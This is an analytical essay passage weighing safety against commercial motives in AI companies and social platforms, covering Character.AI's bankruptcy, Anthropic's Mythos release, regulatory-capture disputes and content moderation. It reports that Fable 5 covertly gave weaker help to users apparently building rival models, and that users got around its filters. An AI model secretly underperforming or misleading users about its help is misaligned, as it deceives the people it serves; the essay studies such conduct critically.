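Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits early in 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But it said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

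The bankruptcy exposed a weakness in relying on liability. A company about to run out of money has little to lose from another lawsuit, and a buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take over the business without the seller's old debts. The buyer would be liable for new harm, but it might judge the risk differently and let minors back in. Two days after the filing, forty attorneys general objected that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a purchaser could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

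The states had grounds for concern, because the draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions they had asked for, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 2 December the company named a winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. Its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), says the new owner is committed to keeping the existing safety standards. The sale excludes minors' accounts and data, according to 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026), which partly addresses the states' privacy objections. It doesn't require the buyer to keep minors out of open-ended chats. A court still has to consider the sale at a hearing in December, and state regulators still oppose it, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells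 app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

OpenAI has far more money, and therefore far more to lose in court. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight other states did so on 14 October. That week, private plaintiffs filed five more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. A California court is handling many of the earlier private cases together.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. In their complaints, the states call the company's safety efforts a façade, citing an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, the age rating on its app, and guardrails that users can easily get around. These are still allegations, but if the states win, a company could have to pay damages for announcing a safeguard that turns out to be mostly for show.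 Some companies might then build better safeguards, while others might say less about the ones they have.

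## Safety warnings suspected of promoting a product or holding back rivals

A company that calls its AI model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers that the model is powerful. If it then asks for laws against dangerous AI, those laws may restrict its competitors more than itself. Anthropic has been suspected of using safety warnings both to promote its products and to hold back rivals.

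On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company instead offered it to about fifty organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to give defenders a head start.

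Critics suggested two other explanations, that Anthropic wanted publicity and that it didn't have enough computing power to serve the model to everyone. Both could be true along with the safety explanation.

### How dangerous Mythos was

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at developing exploits "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release.

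The outside evidence is strongest on exploit development. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of that skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the institute reports that the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. But the testers found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and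 limits*.

There is less evidence that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Anthropic announced that it had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", or flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, objected that Anthropic's claims were vague. Such a count does mean little unless readers also know how serious the flaws were, how many false alarms came with them, and how many an older model would have found on the same budget.

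Epoch AI tried to fill some of these gaps and found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May at 21 large organisations was more than three times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, although those tools had already left fairly few flaws to find.

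Anthropic was therefore describing a real danger, and the reason it gave matches the skill that improved most. This makes it more likely that safety was a real reason, but a company can also publicise a real danger because doing so is good for business.

### Publicity

Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking ability to its general skill at understanding and modifying complex software. Anyone who believed the company's warning about hacking therefore had a reason to want the model for ordinary programming. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. About a quarter of Americans call AI leaders' warnings marketing, and they may have cases like Mythos in mind.

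Safety talk can also put customers off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, says that by the 1930s airlines had learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertisements, even mountains and night flying. She thinks Amodei is making the mistake they avoided, though she also reports his view that a safety-first image reassures corporate buyers. The comparison with airlines is limited because a software company may well want the capabilities that make a model dangerous, while a plane's ability to crash has no value to passengers.

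The rise in valuation shows that Anthropic benefited, but not that it withheld Mythos to get attention. A powerful new model gets plenty of attention even when it's released immediately, and the company can then sell it too. By withholding Mythos, Anthropic seems to have given up two months of sales, unless it couldn't have served those customers anyway.

### The shortage of computing power

Anthropic was short of capacity. Its annualised sales more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and its service became less reliable as its servers failed to keep up with demand. The same report, which appears under The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, quotes a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public before the launch. In it, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to make the model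 "much more efficient before any general release".

The Financial Times also reported on computing capacity as a possible reason for the restriction, and Amodei denied it. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the suspicion had grown by May, while Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety.

The draft makes "purely" hard to accept. Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of anything, and apparently meant to publish it, so the company had no obvious reason to invent the problem. If the draft was accurate, Anthropic would have delayed a general release for a while even if Mythos had been harmless. The danger could still have played a part, just as Hotel D had two reasons that were each enough on their own.

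The shortage also makes withholding the model weaker evidence of concern for safety. A company gives up much less money by refusing to sell its best model when its servers are full than when they are idle, because serving Mythos would have taken capacity from customers already paying for something else. The $100 million in credits was not a great sacrifice either, since it equaled about two days' revenue at the sales rate of early 2026 and presumably cost Anthropic less than its face value.

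On the other hand, a shortage doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose. If capacity had been the only problem, it could have raised the price until demand fell, or served its best customers first. It did charge a lot for Mythos Preview, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. But it selected the users for the software they maintained and gave much of the usage away. (Some of them were also the kind of customer that any AI company would want to impress.)

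### The public release in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that filters passed risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

Marcus took this as proof that the danger had been hype, since a model that was too dangerous in April was no longer too dangerous by June. But Anthropic released a newer model with its riskiest abilities blocked. In an April statement quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeed, the company had also said that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to let people use models of that class safely. The release followed that plan, though it came rather quickly.

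The reason for the June release is less clear. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said it was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). But Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Fable 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the company had found a cheaper way to run such models. Better filters, lower costs or the coming share sale could each explain the date. Knowing when the filters passed their tests and when the new capacity became available would help distinguish between these explanations.

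What Anthropic blocked is more informative than when it released the model. A shortage of servers gives a company no reason to refuse questions about hacking specifically. Anthropic was still withholding the dangerous abilities once it had enough servers to sell everything else, even though, as Penn admitted, the filters would also block some legitimate scientific and security work. This suggests that it wouldn't have released Mythos without filters in April even with servers to spare. However, a company worried only about lawsuits or its reputation might have done the same.

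Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around the filters, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. The company protested that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. This defence was awkward because Anthropic had called its model exceptional, although the comparison covered only one narrow technique, not everything the model could do. Lawfare, a legal news site, reports that access returned on 1 July.

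### Sincere and self-serving

Marcus sums up Anthropic's behaviour as "Scare, hype, release." In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with the cynics but can believe that Mythos was unusually capable and the caution justified. He also thinks that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about safety, but it bothers him that each policy they derive from that concern "happens to be great for business".

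One of his examples is a limit that Anthropic placed on Fable 5 at launch. When someone appeared to be using the model to develop an advanced language model, Fable would give less effective help without telling them. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards, and estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8.

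This measure directly hindered rivals but put Anthropic at almost no disadvantage, since it continued to use its own models to develop their successors. Slowing only other companies is consistent with a concern for safety if Anthropic really is more careful than they are, but every company is inclined to think that of itself. The secrecy is harder to defend, because customers who don't know they are getting deliberately worse answers can't complain or go elsewhere.

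Thompson also mentions Anthropic's decision to keep data from all use of Fable for 30 days, including data from business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. The company said it needed the data to catch people bypassing its safeguards and would not train on it. Thompson expects the company to train on it eventually because the data is so valuable.

Proof that Anthropic's leaders were sincere would largely answer Marcus's complaint but do little to answer Thompson's, since people convinced of their own good intentions can find a safety reason for almost anything they want to do. Thompson's account fits the evidence better because it explains the filters, the choice of partners and the convenient policies, whereas Marcus has to treat the measured jump in hacking ability as a lucky accident.

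### GPT-2 as a precedent

Marcus's main evidence is that some of the same people had done this before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version because it was concerned that people would use the program to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, worked on the announcement.

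OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February it published a version about a twelfth of the full size, followed by larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published a reproduction of the full model, for which they had used about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

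Critics remember the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm. It mostly was one for that model, but it was more reasonable as a prediction about the technology. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert propaganda campaigns had been using its much stronger later models, but that they didn't seem to have gained much of an audience from it.

A sincere staged release also looks like "scare, hype, release" from outside. The company warns of a danger, holds the product back while it and others investigate, and releases it if they find nothing serious. The sequence is therefore poor evidence of motive. It is more useful to ask whether the company learned anything during the delay that could have changed its mind. OpenAI had outside researchers study GPT-2 during the delay, including some who tested whether it could produce extremist propaganda.

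OpenAI also could never have taken GPT-2 back after releasing it, because it was giving the model away as a file that anyone could copy. Anthropic runs Fable on computers that it controls, and could switch it off within hours in June. OpenAI therefore had more reason to hesitate before releasing a weak model than Anthropic would have with an equally weak one.

OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so its commercial interest lay mainly in the publicity, which may have been valuable. It set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft in July. With GPT-3 in 2020, it stopped giving its most advanced models away and charged for access. OpenAI was unusually open about its mixed motives. Its stated reasons included that sales would pay for research and that controlling access made it easier to stop misuse. Restricting access, which had been a precaution in 2019, was now also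 part of how OpenAI made money.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A safety warning can benefit a company through the law as well as through publicity. The economist Bruce Yandle described how this happens in a 1983 essay on why some regulations attract odd supporters. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because legal shops had to close for the day.

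Each group contributes something the other lacks, and they can do this without meeting or even liking each other. The Baptists provide a moral argument that a politician can repeat in public. The bootleggers have money at stake, which gives them a lasting reason to support politicians who keep the law in place.

The "bootleggers and Baptists" account helps explain why certain rules pass and survive. It doesn't show that the rules are bad, since a ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. It also reveals little about any one supporter's motives, because an AI company may sincerely support a safety rule and also profit from it.

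The two motives often lead people to support different versions of a rule. A Baptist should welcome any rule that reduces drinking, while a bootlegger needs one that closes the liquor shops but leaves bootlegging alone, and would object to more police on country roads. To judge how much commercial interest motivates a company, it helps to ask which version of a rule it supports and whether that version would cost it more or less than its rivals.

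### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

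Anthropic had opposed a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. It had also endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents and requires the larger developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Amodei replied that the law's main requirements did not apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

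On SB 53, Amodei's argument is stronger than Sacks's. The start-ups Sacks called victims bear little or none of the cost, while Anthropic, with revenue in the billions, is fully covered. OpenAI and Google are fully covered too, but they had already published similar safety plans and wouldn't have had to spend much more than Anthropic did to comply. A company trying to use regulation to hold back smaller rivals would have asked for a law with high fixed costs and no exemption for small companies.

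The charge has more force against Anthropic's proposals in general. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, who thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, complains that the company wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Such a rule costs Anthropic little and may cost a less careful rival a lot. But a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it early and then want others to follow. Where Anthropic adopted a practice before any law on it was expected, it paid the expense with no assurance that rivals would ever have to do the same.

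Sacks, who invests in technology companies, may himself gain from lighter regulation. As with Anthropic, this is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

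*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Musk endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared and Altman did so later that day. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down before any law made them. If they didn't, he wrote, it would be clear that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season "psyop".

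It is too harsh to judge a company's warnings insincere because it won't slow down alone. It would bear the whole cost, and the danger might hardly shrink if its rivals carried on. Someone who sincerely fears a race can therefore stay in it and still want everyone to slow down together. A company that fears nothing would also stay in, so staying in doesn't show whether a company's warnings are sincere.

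Sacks had a better point about what the companies might get in return. Wallstreetcn's *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价* summarises an interview in which he argued that safety is a company's basic duty and that companies shouldn't use it to bargain for exemptions from liability or antitrust law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei himself wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. If the leading companies could agree to slow down, each could spend less on the race without fear of falling behind, which would benefit them even if AI were perfectly safe. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than have the government approve models.

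The proposals differ in who would pay for them:

| Proposal | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evaluators in every leading company | Some money and privacy, and it went first | Higher for companies with weaker safety practices |
| A common limit on the speed of progress | Slower growth, but it keeps its position | Slower growth, and less chance to overtake |
| Slowing no further than the lead over China allows, while keeping export controls | Little | Chinese companies remain short of advanced chips |
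| Slowing down alone, as Sacks demanded | High | None; they catch up |

Only the last would clearly hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, and Anthropic did not propose it. Amodei wrote, apparently as reassurance, that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf reads the whole plan as proposals that "all benefit Anthropic", which he says is currently winning the race. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's share sale.

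Altman told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing the offering gives up a chance to raise money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement on social media. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had been in a good position to sell shares, which is uncertain if Karpf is right that Anthropic was beating it. Altman also acknowledged that safety measures have "significant costs" and said that slowing down would be worth them, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to host evaluators too.

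A company that is behind its rivals can also gain from a slowdown. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he incorporated an AI company the same month. Critics suspected that he wanted time to catch up. Since a slowdown can help companies whether they are ahead or behind, critics can accuse almost any supporter of self-interest. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that it wasn't clearly good for every large AI company.

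In November, Amodei answered the doubts about his motives more directly. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. He also outlines legislation that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic, which had loosened its own pause commitments earlier in the year, says it has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily.

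How strongly a leading AI company's support for a limit on AI suggests sincerity depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the company's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and its rival's scores 90. If the law lets each improve by 5 points a year, the leader will still be 10 points ahead in three years. If the law instead stops everyone at 105 until they can prove that their models are safe, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while its rival closes the gap. The second rule would hold the leader back more than its rival, so the leader's support for it would be much better evidence of sincerity.

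## Disputes over why platforms remove and restrict content

Social media platforms have cited safety to justify restrictions for much longer than AI companies have. Content moderation (removing, hiding or labelling users' posts) would invite suspicion even if every platform did it honestly, because the platform writes the rules and decides in private whether a post breaks them. Outsiders who try to investigate may lose their access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University, citing privacy.

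Most platforms also depend on advertising for income. In *Advertising as governance*, Joseph and Bishop (2024) describe how platforms sell advertisers space on creators' videos, judge which videos are suitable for advertising, and share the revenue with the creators. They regard this as a form of governance shaped by what advertisers want.

Advertisers and safety teams often want the same posts removed. A terrorist recruitment video endangers people, and companies don't want their advertisements next to one, so removing it doesn't reveal the platform's motive. Distinguishing evidence is an observation that is more likely if safety was the real reason than if it was a pretext, and it has to come from posts on which the two groups disagree. For example, a sober discussion of a mass shooting is harmless but bad for advertising, while a cheerful video promoting a dangerous diet may be the reverse.

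### Tumblr's ban on adult content

On 3 December 2018 the blogging platform Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content two weeks later. Its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, said he wanted Tumblr to be "a safe place for creative expression", according to BGR's *Tumblr Is Banning All Adult Content In A Major Shift*. He also pointed out that plenty of other sites had adult content (*Tumblr bans porn to clean up the blogging platform*, 2018). That remark sounds more like a choice about what business to be in than a safety warning, though the ban could still have protected Tumblr's younger users.

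Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its App Store the month before, over child pornography. The digital rights group EFF thought the ban was a reaction to the removal. SiliconANGLE (2018) also blamed Tumblr's owner, the phone company Verizon, saying its ownership of a large free platform for sharing porn "was never going to end well".

The App Store removal gave Tumblr both a safety reason and a commercial reason to ban all explicit images. It exposed a serious failure to protect children, and it cut Tumblr off from new iPhone users. But Tumblr already prohibited images of child abuse, and D'Onofrio told readers in the announcement not to confuse that rule with the new one. The new ban might have made illegal images easier to find, because moderators would no longer have to guess anyone's age, but it also covered a great deal of legal material made by and for adults.

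A former Tumblr engineer told Vox at the time that the ban had been in preparation for about six months and would have happened anyway. If so, Apple affected the date more than the policy. One anonymous former employee is weak evidence, but what happened under the next owner also supports the claim. Verizon sold Tumblr in 2019 to Automattic, whose chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, wrote in 2022 that app stores and credit card companies made a porn-friendly Tumblr impossible. Tumblr allowed nudity again that year, but not explicit sex. Automattic had little enthusiasm for the ban but kept much of it for business reasons, so those reasons would probably have been enough to bring about the ban in 2018 too. Tumblr therefore resembles hotel B or hotel D, but this evidence doesn't show which.

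Like Character.AI's teenagers, the users Tumblr lost to the ban may have brought in little money, since advertisers don't pay much to appear next to pornography. Even so, the ban looked expensive, and one Twitter user quoted by BGR compared it to McDonald's giving up burgers.

Many users objected to more than the stated reason for the ban. In *The demise of #NSFW*, Sybert (2021) examined 238 Tumblr posts about the ban and found people disputing the owners' right to govern the platform at all, an objection that proof of D'Onofrio's sincerity wouldn't have answered.

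### YouTube's removal of advertising from videos

YouTube gave a commercial reason for withholding advertising revenue from some videos, but many creators suspected a political one. The company shares this revenue with creators who qualify, but withholds it from videos that break its "advertiser-friendly" guidelines, though the videos stay on the site. Creators call this demonetization.

Complaints increased sharply in August 2016, when the popular creator Philip DeFranco told viewers that he had lost advertising on some videos for strong language and graphic content. YouTube had begun to notify creators more clearly but had not changed its rules. Creators learned from the notices how broad the rules were, with restrictions on "controversial or sensitive subjects", including war, political conflict and natural disasters.

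In spring 2017 AT&T and Johnson & Johnson threatened to pull their advertisements after news reports about terrorist and antisemitic videos. YouTube tightened its enforcement, and did so again after later scandals, including one in 2019 over paedophiles' use of family channels. Some of these scandals involved real dangers, but demonetizing a video does little to protect viewers, who can still watch it. At most it discourages people from making similar videos. It makes more sense as a way to reassure advertisers, even though YouTube gives up its own share of the revenue.

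After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, YouTube demonetized a video about it by Casey Neistat, a creator with millions of subscribers, while the television host Jimmy Kimmel's monologues on the same subject kept their advertisements. A rule meant to protect viewers from the subject would have treated the two alike. Neistat suspected that the reason was a deal that let Kimmel's network, ABC, sell its own advertisements. That explanation would be purely commercial but not necessarily dishonest, since companies that buy time on Kimmel's show know roughly what it will contain.

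The evidence mostly supports the reason YouTube gave. Creators were angry because the company also promoted itself as an open platform for expression, and because it enforced the guidelines unevenly and rarely explained its decisions.

### The closures that followed FOSTA-SESTA

Craigslist, a classified advertising site, was even blunter about its reasons. On 21 March 2018 the US Senate passed FOSTA-SESTA, a law meant to stop sex trafficking online. An earlier law, Section 230, protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. FOSTA-SESTA removed part of that protection and made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Within two days Craigslist had closed its US personal ads, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week.

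Here the safety justification came from Congress, and Craigslist cited only its liability when it closed its personal ads. A critic could therefore call the closure cowardly or excessive, but could not accuse the company of using safety as a pretext. The timing supports Craigslist's account, because it had carried the ads for many years with much the same risks to users and closed them when the law was about to change.

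Fear of liability probably made Craigslist too cautious. Most people looking for a date had nothing to do with trafficking, but they posted for free, so Craigslist lost little revenue by turning them away. Even a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit would have outweighed that revenue.

It is doubtful that the closures made people safer. By early 2021 federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor. Sex workers said that losing the sites had made it harder to screen clients. Some critics thought legal risk was behind Tumblr's ban too. EFF's *What Tumblr’s Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* blames a law, apparently this one, that forces companies into decisions that "make others unsafe".

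### Age checks at Discord and Roblox

In January 2026, Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, began requiring people worldwide to pass an age check before they could chat. Most let software estimate their age from their face. Roblox then limited which age groups could talk to each other, and said the aim was to keep adults from contacting children they didn't know.

Roblox also had legal reasons, since Louisiana, Kentucky and Texas had all sued it over child safety in the second half of 2025. As at Character.AI, the delay counts against the idea that the company acted as soon as it understood the danger, because journalists had been reporting on predators there for years. The design counts in Roblox's favour because separating age groups addresses this particular harm. It also makes the platform less sociable, which an entertainment company would be reluctant to do. Still, a company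 that wanted only to win its lawsuits might choose the same design.

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, introduced age checks in Britain and Australia in 2025. British law required checks for some kinds of content, so Discord would have had to act there whatever it thought about safety, which makes its motives hard to infer. In February 2026 it announced that it would give every account worldwide teenage settings unless it had established that the user was an adult. This plan is better evidence of its motives, because most countries had no law requiring it. But such laws were spreading, and Discord had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, which gave it a reason to look respectable to investors.

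Many users suspected that Discord wanted their data. In October 2025, the company had disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, collected to settle disputes over age. The breach gave people a good reason not to hand over a passport, but it was evidence of how well Discord could protect documents and gave almost no information about why it asked for them. If Discord wanted the data for its own use, it would keep and use it. Discord said it would not, but outsiders couldn't check. After weeks of protest, it postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year and said that more than 90% of users would never have to verify their age.

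The public may be more supportive of age checks than Discord's users were. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 3 August 2026, a majority of Americans in both parties supported more rules for social media companies, including compulsory age checks to keep younger children off (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*). Many of those who favour compulsory checks were probably thinking of children rather than of having their own faces scanned.

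### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, withdrew a safety measure, citing free expression. It had been paying outside organisations to check posts, and it labelled those they rated false and showed them to fewer people. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta's moderation involved too many mistakes and too much censorship. In the United States, notes written by users would replace the fact-checkers, and Meta would rely more on users to report lesser violations before it acted.

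Critics thought Meta was trying to please Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency and had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. The government's antitrust case against the company was due for trial in April. When asked whether his threats had influenced the decision, Trump said "probably", but he had no special knowledge of Zuckerberg's motives and had an incentive to claim credit. Saving money is a weaker explanation, because Meta said it had spent about $100 million on fact-checking over several years, and its revenue in 2024 alone was more than $160 billion.

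Meta's argument doesn't quite fit its decision to end fact-checking in the United States. It estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes, which is a good reason to remove fewer posts. But fact-checkers didn't remove posts, so the estimate is no reason to drop them. Meta also kept the programme in other countries for the time being. If labels amounted to censorship in the United States, they presumably did elsewhere too, although a company might reasonably try out a replacement in one country first.

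On the other side, Zuckerberg had defended free expression in a 2019 speech and argued against policing politicians' claims. An opinion stated more than five years before the decision is harder to dismiss as an excuse for it, though a determined sceptic can discount the speech because Trump was president then too. The fact-checking programme had begun in December 2016, a month after an election whose losers blamed their defeat on false stories on Facebook. Both decisions followed a change in which politicians Meta had most reason to fear. Both seem likely to have had mixed motives, and people who saw only principle in one and only business in the other were probably judging by which policy they liked.

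### The theories users form when nobody gives a reason

In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, Suzor, West and colleagues (2019) analysed 380 reports that users had sent to Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017, after a platform removed their content or suspended their account. In 108 of the reports, the user wasn't sure what content had prompted the removal or suspension. Only 190 users felt confident that they understood the platform's action.

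More than half, 214 people, gave their own explanation for the platform's actions. Ninety-six suspected political motives. Others blamed businesses that disliked their views, and one person who advertised an organic farm shop on Twitter suspected either political censorship or a favour to large companies. The political theories contradicted each other. Supporters of Trump and of Bernie Sanders both thought platforms were against them. One conservative blamed young moderators steeped in identity politics, while a feminist suspected men who were hostile to women.

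The figures show how such theories arise, but not how common they are among all moderated users, because these people chose to complain to a site run by campaigners. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 users who had experienced moderation and studied their "folk theories", the explanations people work out for themselves. Suzor and colleagues, citing that work, say users often blame biased moderators and undue outside influence.

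Conservatives and progressives can both sincerely see bias against themselves even when there is none. Suppose a platform removes 2% of political posts, whatever their politics, and a conservative user's feed is 90% conservative. About 90% of the removals this user notices will be of conservative posts. A progressive user whose feed is 90% progressive will mostly notice removals of progressive posts. Both users' observations are accurate, but they lack a comparison of the removal rates for each side, which would show that the rates are equal.

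Some users run their own comparisons to find out why a platform restricted their content. In 90 videos about demonetization that YouTube creators posted between August 2016 and June 2018, creators on the left, right and centre suspected political motives. One creator uploaded the same video twice, with "gay couple" in one title and "straight couple" in the other, and lost advertising only on the first. This is better evidence than a complaint alone, but YouTube's software was also erratic. Another creator had a video demonetized twice and approved on the third try. If the software rejected a borderline video half the time at random, a test with two titles would produce the "gay couple" result one time in four. Repeating the test dozens of times would settle whether the title mattered, but not whether YouTube disliked gay people, thought advertisers did, or had trained its software badly.

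Secret restrictions are the hardest to investigate. A platform "shadowbans" people when it hides their posts from others without telling them. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, in which 9.2% of American social media users believed they had been shadowbanned in the past year. According to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*, these users most often blamed their political or social views. Companies deny quietly suppressing content, but they could say this whether or not it was true, and users can't easily check because a hidden post looks the same to its author as an unpopular one.

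Some of the suspicion has a basis. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* notes that past research has found that platforms disproportionately moderate Black and transgender users. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship* concludes that there is little empirical evidence that platforms over-moderate conservatives. It attributes uneven treatment to the way companies write policies, biased training data, and software that misses context, all of which can have this effect without anyone intending it. Yet in a representative survey of 1,207 Americans, people in both parties blamed biased judgment more than anything else for mistakes in handling misleading posts.

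A specific explanation would reduce the guesswork, and European Union law now requires platforms to give one. But it might not persuade everyone. One user in Suzor and colleagues' data, who was suspended over a conspiracy theory, took the suspension as proof of a cover-up.

### Suspicion of politics and suspicion of money

National surveys find plenty of distrust, but their questions are mostly about politics. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,133 adults in February 2024. Respondents said how likely they thought it was that social media sites intentionally censor political viewpoints the sites find objectionable, and separately, whose views they thought major technology companies support. Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

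| | Censorship is likely | Companies favour liberals | Companies favour conservatives | Companies treat both equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 83% | 44% | 15% | 37% |
| Republicans | 93% | 71% | 6% | 22% |
| Democrats | 74% | 22% | 25% | 50% |

The overall figure for censorship was 72% in 2018. Democrats accounted for most of the recent rise, with their figure going from 66% to 74% between 2022 and 2024 while the figure for Republicans barely changed.

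People can believe that platforms censor political views without believing that they favor one side. If 83% of adults think censorship is likely and 37% think companies support both sides equally, at least 20% think both, as do at least 24% of Democrats. The two questions name slightly different sets of companies, which may explain part of the overlap. But some of these people may think that platforms suppress extreme views of every kind, as a company concerned mainly with advertisers would.

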